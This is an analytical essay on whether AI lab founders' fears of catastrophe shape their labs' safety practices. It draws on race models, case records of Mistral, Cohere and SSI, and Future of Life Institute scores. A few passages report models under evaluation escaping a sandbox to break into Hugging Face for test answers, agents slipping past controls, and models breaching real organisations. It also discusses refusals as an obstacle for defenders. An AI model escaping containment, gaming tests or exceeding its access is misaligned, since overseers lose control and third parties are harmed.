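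*Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016) argued that Fitza's method overstated the role of chance, and noted that earlier estimates of the CEO effect on performance were most often about 15%. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) replied that, under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method is used.

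Profit is a harsh test of an executive's influence, since a recession or a rival's mistake can outweigh anything the executive does. Safety practice is more like corporate social responsibility (CSR), which a firm largely chooses. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) studied CSR for this reason in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* and attributed about 30% of the variation to chief executives. The figure held up across two rating databases and for a set of successions that the firms had not initiated. It also depends on the comparison used. In the paper's example, three successive chief executives score 5, 10 and 12. The second contributed 1 point relative to the average of all three, which is 9, but 5 points relative to her predecessor. The paper compares leaders with their predecessors, which produces larger CEO effects.

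Even if 30% is right, it measures a leader's total effect, and beliefs are only one source of that effect. In *CEO Values and Corporate ESG Performance*, Li, Tosun and Eshraghi tried to measure values directly for the chief executives of S&P 500 companies over a decade. A difference of one standard deviation on their index was associated with an environmental, social and governance performance score about 2% higher. A leader's measured values can evidently predict little even when the leader matters a good deal.

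None of these methods transfers easily to AI labs. Researchers can separate a chief executive's effect from the firm's only if the firm has had more than one chief executive, and most of the labs still have their first. They therefore can't statistically separate Mensch's influence on Mistral from Mistral's own character.

### Policies for show and talk without cost

A firm's conduct can differ from its leader's beliefs even when the leader has plenty of freedom to act. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described one way this happens, now known as decoupling. Organisations adopt formal policies because outsiders expect respectable organisations to have them, and they gain approval for doing so, but they keep the policies from affecting daily work.

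A lab's frontier safety framework can easily differ from its practice, since a sceptical founder can publish one just to honour the Seoul commitments. The same gap can arise under a worried founder, if the testing team gets its results the day before a launch that nobody intends to delay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their dangerous-capability evaluations. Such stories often come from departing staff with grievances, but outsiders have few other ways to learn how a lab made a decision. A framework is better evidence of practice if the lab has delayed or restricted a model because of it.

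A founder's statements about risk may not reveal what he believes. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and doesn't commit him to anything. A costly signal is an action that is worthwhile for a sincere person but not for an insincere one. Suppose that delaying a model for three months costs a lab $100 million but improves its reputation by $60 million. A founder who privately thinks the model is harmless would lose $40 million by waiting. A founder who thinks the delay prevents harm, and would pay $50 million to prevent it, would come out $10 million ahead. Only the second founder would wait, so the delay reveals something about his beliefs. Both founders might sign a statement about extinction, because signing costs them nothing.

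A founder who admits that his own product is dangerous risks losing customers and inviting regulation, so the admission is more credible than a warning about a competitor's product. But a sacrifice can have more than one motive. OpenAI gave something up with its pause of September 2026, but its agents had just slipped past its controls, and it also had lawsuits and regulators to think about. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the sacrifice alone would suggest.

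### Competition

A founder who sincerely intends to act on his fears may still give up caution to keep up with rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In one model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on precautions does. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad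 as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Capabilities range from 0 to 1 (μ = 1), and a rival's win is worth nothing to either team (*e* = 1). If both start with safety *s* = 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that the winner avoids disaster, each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier by 0.01. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the gain (0.01 × 0.5) equals the loss. The general solution for *n* teams is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With these two teams, the chance of disaster is 50%, even though both know the odds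 exactly and neither wants the disaster.

With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams' enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, both choose complete safety. In the original case, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. It is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

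Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same view of the danger, but their rules can also be applied to two teams that disagree, a case they did not calculate. Suppose team A correctly believes that taking no precautions makes a disaster certain, team B believes it makes a disaster only 50% likely, and each knows the other's opinion. B thinks each cut in safety adds half as much risk as A thinks it does, and settles at a safety level of about 0.06. If A stayed at 0.5, the level both teams would choose if they shared its view, it would win fewer than one race in six. A therefore lowers its level to about 0.35, and still wins only one race in four. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 87%. If B's view were correct, the same safety levels would make the chance about 43%.

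Belief predicts practice in this example, since the worried team is much more careful than its rival. But it is less careful than it would have been if its rival had shared its fears. Ranking labs by how careful they are could therefore give the same order as ranking their founders by how worried they are, even if every lab did less than its founder thought wise.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied which team an outsider should subsidise when teams disagree about how much it costs to make AI safe. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one team thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the other team. If the teams' views are closer, subsidising the more worried one can backfire, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. These results come from solving many numerical cases, so they are regularities in a model and not theorems.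 Still, they count against assuming that money for a worried founder always makes the industry safer.

Models of this kind differ on whether the size of the danger affects a firm's decision to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it has no effect if a catastrophe would hit both racers whoever caused it and each expects the other to go ahead regardless. Each firm then expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether or not it races. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and stop. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh quote Hassabis and Amodei, who both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

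In Fudenberg and Koh's model, trust is a firm's confidence that its rival is rational and not a company that will never stop. When trust is low and firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A founder's opinion of other founders may then matter as much as his opinion of AI. Public remarks like Mensch's "Don't pace" could make rivals less willing to wait, although Mistral's distance from the frontier limits the effect.

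The main experimental evidence comes from a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' risk preferences, measured beforehand, did not predict who played unsafely, and raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

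Across 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically fragile. People who played unsafely in the first round were more likely to do so later, which may reflect lasting personal differences. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the findings need repeating. The game also differs importantly from the real case because the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and everyone knew its size, whereas founders disagree about the size of a risk that would fall on everyone.

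### When the company shapes the founder's views

If founders' beliefs match their labs' practices, the labs may have shaped the beliefs, even if the founders are sincere. People readily find merit in arguments that suit them, and founders hear such arguments every day from investors, customers and staff. Beliefs and practices would then match just as closely as if the founder had shaped the lab, but replacing the founder would change little, because the successor would soon hold similar opinions.

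Chin, Hambrick and Treviño measure a person's beliefs from before they took the job. This works for Musk, Altman and Sutskever, whose concern about AI was on record before they founded xAI, OpenAI and SSI respectively. Mensch and Gomez seem to have joined the public debate only as chief executives, so there is no earlier record to compare with what they say now.

Self-selection also complicates the link between beliefs and safety practices. People who fear AI sometimes start labs because they expect someone else to build it if they don't. Musk has given this reason for taking part, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such a founder has good reason to hurry, since he regards a rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster. In the race model this is high enmity, which reduces safety. Two founders who fear AI equally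 could therefore run quite different labs if one distrusts the competition more.

Many people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe refuse to build powerful AI. They work elsewhere or campaign for a ban, and don't appear in comparisons of founders. Worried founders are the ones who decided that building it was acceptable, so comparing them with sceptical founders probably understates how much fear changes what people do.

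Self-selection also puts worried founders near the frontier, because someone who hopes to influence how superintelligence arrives has to compete with the labs closest to building it. A founder who expects AI to remain a useful tool can run a good business with less advanced models. Frontier labs would probably test more than smaller ones even if their founders weren't worried, so it is hard to separate the effect of a founder's fear from the effect of being at the frontier. Exceptions are more informative, such as a sceptic with the money to compete at the frontier, which is roughly Zuckerberg's position at Meta.

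## The records of Mistral, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence

Mistral, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are all smaller than the frontier labs, and as far as outsiders can tell, none of them has built the world's most capable model. They are useful to compare because a place at the frontier cannot explain the differences between them. Their safety records do not fit the idea that founders' fears decide how careful a lab is. If they did, SSI would have the best record, and Mistral and Cohere would have similar, weaker ones.

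### Mistral

Mistral released Large 3, an open-weight model, in December 2025. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, includes practical instructions for engineers, such as the settings for running the model across eight processors. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a catalogue page for the same model, lists the collection and labelling of its training and testing data as "undisclosed". Without those details, an outsider can't check whether test questions also appeared in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

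The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found little or nothing to assess in Mistral's testing for dangerous capabilities. Mistral had not published its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or a specification of how its models should behave. It was one of four companies, out of the nine in the Index, that did not answer the Institute's questionnaire. None of the nine had run a human uplift study on the flagship model under review.

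Mistral did more testing with its next model, Large 4. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview of the trillion-parameter model but held back the weights until the end of the month. It said that cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming the model in the meantime, attacking it to find weaknesses. Mistral gave them a version with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is a sound method, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Leading labs similarly test versions trained to help without refusing.

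Mistral had good reason to test Large 4 for cyber risk. By its account, the preview ranked among the top five models on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index. One of the index's tests requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82% on this test, higher than any other model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

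Mistral cites other models' refusals as a reason to buy its own models. It argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that criminals jailbreak the closed models anyway, so the refusals mostly obstruct defenders. The first point is hard to dispute, but anyone who can reproduce a vulnerability is partway to exploiting it, and an open-weight model gives that ability to anyone who downloads it.

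The timetable makes it harder to tell how much the testing could have changed. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would release the weights once security tests were complete. But Mistral had announced the testing and the month of release in the same post, which suggests that it did not expect a result that would stop the release. It released the weights on schedule on 29 October, after three more weeks of training, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). During those weeks the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the red-teamers also received the later versions, their findings describe a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

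The outside testing Mistral described when it released the weights largely measured the model's usefulness. Security companies tried the model on finding and patching flaws, and the consultancy Booz Allen praised its detection rate and cost. Buyers can learn from such tests whether the model helps defenders, but not how much it would help an attacker with little skill, which an uplift study would estimate.

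Mistral also reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests taken from three public test sets, the highest rate it had measured among open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94%, Google's Gemma 4 refused 84%, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused 51%. Mistral ran this comparison itself. Large 4 still failed to refuse about one request in thirty, and Mistral tested it as released, before any user had tried to train the refusals away.

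Mistral's other protections apply only on its own servers. The news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) relays Mistral's warning that the safeguards on its online service do not transfer to copies that customers run themselves, and that those customers must build their own. Mistral adjusts its service's safeguards by monitoring live use, which it cannot do for copies on other people's machines. It takes a similar position in its military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company builds defence applications but disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy them.

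The extra danger from releasing Large 4 may still be small. In Mistral's chart of the cyber index, the final version of Large 4 scored 51%, while two Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 56% and 57%. Attackers who want a strong model that no company monitors already have alternatives, and at least one DeepSeek model refuses far less often. This argument holds only while Mistral trails other open models, and Mistral says it aims to lead them.

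#### The missing framework

Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute had found none by June 2026, and no public framework is known to have appeared since, even after the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

Mistral may still have an unpublished safety framework. It signed the EU Code of Practice, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories with the most advanced models must supply their frameworks to the AI Office. A company could comply with that rule without publishing anything, so the Institute's finding would be the same whether or not Mistral had written a confidential framework.

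Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission did not name the companies that received it. Another went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. It is unclear whether Mistral received either set.

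The Seoul pledge was to publish a framework, so a confidential one would not fulfill it. Mistral has published no threshold, so outsiders cannot compare its decision to release Large 4 with any it set beforehand.

#### Outside tests

Several outside tests of Mistral's models covered older versions. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, which handle both images and text, were 60 times more likely than models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce child sexual exploitation material, and 40 times more likely to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

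Ratios like these can mislead because they don't show the underlying rates. A model that gives dangerous answers 40 times as often as another might do so 4% of the time against 0.1%, or 80% against 2%. A dangerous-sounding answer may also contain only information available in a library. Enkrypt sells AI security products, so it profits from alarming results. Still, the comparison models faced the same test, and Enkrypt's choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

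MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, got a much better result. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives that system an overall grade of "Very Good", the second highest of five, on a French-language test that covers hazards including hate, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. The two tests used different models and prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is the output moderation, a filter that checks the model's answers before the user sees them. Mistral can run such a filter on its own service, but someone who downloads a model can leave it out.

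The Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on standard safety benchmarks. ITPro has reported serious flaws in how Mistral's open-weight models resist jailbreaks, but also in those from Meta, OpenAI and Google.

Mensch told Gil in 2024 that generating text never enables very harmful behaviour. By October 2026, his company, Mistral, was having state authorities test a model's cyber skills before releasing it. Mensch's opinion of extreme risks had not changed, so his dismissal of them did not prevent the new testing. But Mistral also hopes to sell Large 4 for cybersecurity, and testers from security firms are potential customers. The safety work Mistral has announced is strongest where it also helps the business.

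### Cohere

Cohere made voluntary safety commitments earlier than Mistral. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a submission to American senators, Cohere claimed to be the only developer of large language models to have signed both the White House's voluntary commitments and Canada's voluntary code of conduct. The White House commitments included security testing before release for dangers including biological and cyber threats. Cohere later signed the Seoul commitments (2024) and the EU Code of Practice.

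In the same submission, Cohere called "stoking existential fear of AI" a distraction, and suggested that the distraction was convenient for established companies. It wanted the government to address bias, misinformation, leaks of sensitive data, and the question of when to keep a human in charge instead. It asked for standard methods of assessing model risk and accepted that regulators might eventually evaluate models formally. A footnote on existential risk cites an article by Gomez.

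The footnote is unusually direct evidence that a founder's opinion became company policy, because Cohere cited its chief executive's article to support its official position. But a submission to lawmakers is a form of lobbying, and outsiders can learn little from it about what Cohere's engineers test.

Cohere published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025, in time for the French summit. The framework covers deliberate misuse, such as generating malware or material that sexually exploits children, and harm in ordinary business use, such as insecure code or decisions that discriminate illegally. Cohere judges how likely and severe these harms are in the settings where its customers use its models.

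Cohere's framework gives little weight to the dangers that dominate other labs' policies, such as help with biological weapons, because Cohere considers research on those dangers immature. The company argues that studies of biological risk look mainly at access to information, neglect the other steps in causing harm, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

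This was a reasonable criticism of much early research, since someone with a written protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But it is a reason to run better studies, such as uplift studies with an internet-only control group, which make the comparison that Cohere found missing. Three months after Cohere published its framework, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a danger threshold, which also suggests that labs could not wait for the research to mature before addressing the question.

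Cohere could have kept its doubts and still protected itself against being wrong by making an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described. A framework that leaves out biological testing doesn't provide that protection, because a later model could acquire a dangerous biological capability without anyone at the company looking for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks do almost nothing to commit companies to looking for previously unknown risks, so this weakness is common, but they scored Cohere's framework the lowest of the twelve they assessed.

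They also looked for an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Cohere, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, mentioned similar roles with little explanation. An outsider reading Cohere's framework could not easily work out who would have the authority to stop a release if an engineer found a serious danger just before it.

Narrow safety testing may suit Cohere's business. The company sells to organisations, so someone seeking help with a pathogen is an unlikely customer. Cohere's technical report on Command A, a 2025 model, covers harmful content and unnecessary refusals, which a business deploying a chatbot, such as a bank, would have good reason to care about.

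Cohere's safeguards have limits similar to Mistral's. The company told the senators in 2023 that customers could run its models on several cloud services or on their own premises. Developers can choose between a strict safety setting and a looser one. Cohere has also released the weights of several models under a non-commercial licence. Unlike Mistral's most permissive licences, it forbids many uses, but Cohere has no technical means of stopping people, such as criminals, who ignore it.

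Cohere's restrictions can still help in ordinary cases, because a business that breaks a licence or contract risks losing its supplier and being sued. Most of Cohere's customers are identifiable organisations, so it has more influence over them than Mistral has over someone who downloads Large 4 anonymously.

Gomez's September 2026 warning about cyberattacks gives some reason to question this approach. The 2025 framework covers malware, so Cohere could take his warning seriously without changing its list of dangers. But it would need to show how well its current models can attack software and what result would lead it to restrict a model.

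### Safe Superintelligence

SSI has a much shorter public record. It had released no notable model or research paper when it announced its deal with Nvidia in July 2026, two years after its founding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It also has no known frontier safety framework. As of early October, it was not known to have made the first release that Globes had thought possible.

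Outsiders' best information about SSI comes from its deal with Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) said that access to its Vera Rubin computing systems would increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold. Nvidia also invested an undisclosed sum in SSI. SiliconANGLE cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth several billion dollars, and puts SSI's valuation at $32 billion.

The companies described SSI's work as a new research direction towards a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. An aligned system reliably pursues what its makers intend. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Neither statement explains what the research is, how SSI measures alignment or how capable its present systems are.

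SSI has raised billions of dollars, sells nothing and is about to train or run much larger systems. Outsiders don't know whether it tests those systems for dangerous capabilities, how it protects them from theft, or whether experimental models can reach the internet. They also don't know which results would make SSI stop a training run, or who would make that decision. Daniel Gross, one of the three founders, ran the company until he left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever and Daniel Levy now lead it.

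Nvidia saw some of SSI's closely guarded research, which the announcement describes as "rare access", but an investor examines research mainly to judge whether it is likely to succeed. As a shareholder and the supplier of SSI's computers, Nvidia also benefits from SSI's growth, and the two companies plan to work together on Nvidia's future products. Nvidia's approval is therefore evidence that SSI's research is promising, but almost no evidence that SSI is careful.

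The chipmaker's access shows that SSI can let outsiders examine its work without publishing it. SSI could presumably make a similar arrangement with a government testing institute or an independent evaluator, under terms that kept its methods secret, and may already have done so privately.

Staff are another possible source of information. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an anonymous reporting channel that the AI Office runs for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, which engineers at Mistral or Cohere could use. The channel would probably reveal little about SSI, because it may not cover companies that have placed no model on the European market.

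#### What silence shows

SSI's lack of a published safety framework is weak evidence that it is careless. Suppose that, among labs with no product, a careful one would publish no framework 60% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should then lower the probability that SSI is careful from 50% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence will be weak whenever careful labs in the same position often publish no framework either.

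SSI can't count as evidence that founders' fears shape their labs until something about its practices becomes public. Few people doubt that Sutskever is sincere, but crediting SSI with good safety practices because he is worried would assume the claim in dispute.

### The three records compared

| | Mistral | Cohere | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's view | Dismisses loss of control, doubts the danger of bioweapons | Thinks a takeover exceptionally improbable, stresses cyberattacks | Built the company around the danger of superintelligence |
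| Testing | Cyber red-teaming of Large 4 with partners and state authorities; little public evidence before that | Harmful content and failures in business use; biological uplift set aside | Unknown |
| Disclosure | Model cards, benchmark scores and refusal rates; no public framework known | A narrow framework and technical reports on models | No notable model or paper; no known framework |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals; further protections only on its own service | Adjustable safety settings; contracts and licences for copies it does not control | Unknown |
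| Voluntary pledges | Seoul, EU Code of Practice | White House, Canada, Seoul, EU Code of Practice | None known |
| Product revenue | Yes | Yes | No |

Mensch and Gomez play down the same extreme risks, yet Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework and Mistral apparently did not. Mistral did arrange for state authorities to test Large 4 by attacking it before releasing the weights, a step that would also suit a lab with a more worried founder. The founders' opinions help explain what each lab's policies leave out. Cohere's framework sets aside the dangers that Gomez considers speculative, and the testing that Mistral has publicised concerns cyberattacks, a practical danger that customers pay to guard against.

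Whether Cohere's record is better than Mistral's depends on how much weight one gives to published promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their work that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. Cohere's framework omits the gravest dangers and might change little at the company, while Mistral's red-teaming could have led to real changes in Large 4. Outsiders would still find it harder to hold Mistral to its testing, because it has no public policy and could skip the exercise for its next model without breaking any rule they know of.

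SSI ranks last on disclosure however the other labs are ranked. It can't be ranked on testing and safeguards because it has no public record on either. Scoring it zero on these would treat secrecy as proof of negligence, while leaving it out of the comparison would remove the case that least fits the idea that founders worried about catastrophic risk run more open labs.

### Does a lab with no product have anything to disclose?

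SSI's defenders can reply that the comparison is unfair because a lab with nothing deployed has little to disclose, and they are largely right. SSI has released no model that would need a model card, and it has no customers whose dangerous requests it would need to block. A lab that never lets the public use its models also avoids the form of misuse that most concerns regulators, in which a stranger uses a model to plan an attack. Mistral has released weights that it can't recall, and SSI, as far as anyone knows, has not.

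The reply fails for dangers that arise while a lab is still building or testing a model. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for test answers, according to Help Net Security. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a setup mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Neither breach depended on the models having customers, so any lab that tests capable agents could make the same mistake, even if it never intends to sell them.

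A lab can also use a model internally long before releasing it. Its researchers may have the model write code or run experiments, with access to the company's most sensitive systems. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leading labs examine this stage poorly. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. SSI may have less internal use to worry about, or it may have more, because it plans to develop its systems internally for as long as possible.

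Theft is a third danger that doesn't depend on release. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. Theft matters most for the systems a lab considers too dangerous to release. Stelling and colleagues therefore expect a framework to include containment measures, meaning security controls that stop outsiders from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out.

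The size of these dangers depends on how capable SSI's systems are, which nobody outside the company and its confidants knows. If they are well behind the models that Mistral gives away, an escape or a theft would add little to the world's risks. That will become less likely over time, because the tenfold increase in computing power announced in July should allow SSI to build considerably stronger systems. SSI's strategy also postpones outside scrutiny. Labs that release a series of models learn from users' attacks on the weaker ones, and a lab that goes straight to superintelligence would have much less of that experience when the stakes were highest. Sutskever conceded part of this point in November 2025, when he put more weight on releasing AI gradually.

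If SSI has found a faster route to powerful AI, publishing its methods could help less careful competitors. This is a reasonable safety argument for keeping research results secret, but it does not apply to most of what a safety policy contains. Without telling a rival how to build its systems, SSI could state which capabilities it tests for, which findings would make it stop training, whether its experimental systems can reach the internet, and who has the authority to shut them down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies on several of these points while keeping their training methods largely secret.

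No American rule is likely to make SSI publish such a policy soon. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use as well as public release. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. SSI has offices in Palo Alto but no product to sell, so it can train much larger systems without publishing a framework. Whether to publish one is up to Sutskever and the people who fund him.

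## Comparing leaders' statements with company safety scores

Scorecards that grade many companies on the same questions allow a wider comparison than the records of three small labs. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, was still the latest in early December.

### How the reviewers grade nine companies

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers tests of each company's flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations and testing by outsiders. Current Harms covers benchmark results, serious incidents and military work. Safety Frameworks covers published policies, and Existential Safety covers research and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers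 company structure and whistleblower protection. Information Sharing covers what a company discloses, which pledges it has signed, and what its leaders tell the public and lawmakers.

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as system cards, research papers and news reports. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

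Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies: five professors, a governance researcher and the founder of a youth advocacy group. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field, on a scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and judged companies against a fixed standard rather than relative to one another. Reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, so one might give the most weight to testing for bioweapons and another to independent audits. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

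The staff chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. They also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company.

| Company | Has its leader warned of catastrophe or signed a statement about it? | Overall score | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
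| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

### Do companies with worried leaders score higher?

The Institute does not group companies by their leaders' opinions, but its scores can be averaged that way. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all warned of catastrophe, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed the call to ban superintelligence. Their five companies average 1.70, compared with 0.75 for the other four. Of those four, Mensch dismisses the extreme risks and Zuckerberg shows little urgency about them, but the heads of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are included only because they have given no known warning.

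With so few companies, one high score can shift an average a lot, so ranks are a safer comparison. When all nine companies are ranked from 1 (Anthropic) to 9 (Mistral), the five with worried leaders hold places 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 18. The lowest possible total is 15. Of the 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, seven give a total of 18 or less. If leaders' opinions were unrelated to the scores, a result at least this favourable to the worried leaders would come up about 6% of the time. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the figure to 11%.

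The gap depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the two groups average 0.77 and 0.75. Excluding them is a harsh test, since it removes the cases that most support a link and leaves only xAI and Z.ai as labs with worried leaders. But those three labs are also among the most capable, so their scores may reflect that position and the money that comes with it.

The three labs share former staff and borrow one another's policies, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence either. Counting them as one case leaves seven cases and raises the 6% to 20%.

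Sorting the leaders into groups also involves judgement. Altman's tone has changed from year to year, Zhang is in the worried group largely because of one signature, and Zuckerberg accepts some of the worry about bioweapons. Moving any of the three to another group would change the comparison.

| Sorting | Average, warned or signed | Average, others | Chance of a ranking this favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
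| As above | 1.70 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Altman moved to the others | 1.55 | 1.05 | 21% |
| Zhang moved to the others | 1.90 | 0.77 | 6% |
| Altman and Zhang both moved | 1.77 | 1.03 | 19% |
| Zuckerberg moved to the worried group | 1.63 | 0.56 | 2% |

Altman's classification affects the result most because OpenAI scores so well. Moving Zhang out of the worried group raises that group's average, since Z.ai was lowering it, but does not change the probability. Musk is then the only worried leader whose company is outside the top three, and xAI's 0.65 is below the other group's 0.77. An analyst could report a probability anywhere from 2% to 21% using only defensible choices.

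Comparing companies in the same country removes some of the differences between them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are both Chinese developers that release open-weight models and face the same regulators. Z.ai's Zhang signed the superintelligence statement, and Alibaba Cloud's leader is not known to have said anything similar, but the companies' scores differ by only 0.01. Among the American companies, Musk has long warned about AI, yet xAI's score is half that of Zuckerberg's Meta.

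### Grading the warnings themselves

Any link between leaders' warnings and company scores is partly built into the scoring. One indicator in the Information Sharing domain measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and communicate them to outsiders. Another records whether the company has endorsed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute itself organised. A leader can therefore raise the company's grade by speaking out, even if the company does not change how it tests or protects its models.

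The survey has a similar effect. The Institute's staff use the answers as evidence and also count answering as an indicator, so a company that ignores the survey can lose marks twice. A founder who regards the Institute as a campaigning opponent has a reason to ignore the survey. Four of the five companies with worried leaders answered it, but only one of the other four, Meta, did.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, the same statement used above to sort the leaders.

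The panel's concern about catastrophic risk is not improper, since people who study the subject for a living tend to be worried about it. The panel was also hard on companies whose leaders share that concern. It gave no company better than a D+ for Existential Safety, and it criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause. Still, a reviewer might read an ambiguous policy more favourably when the company's chief executive takes the danger seriously.

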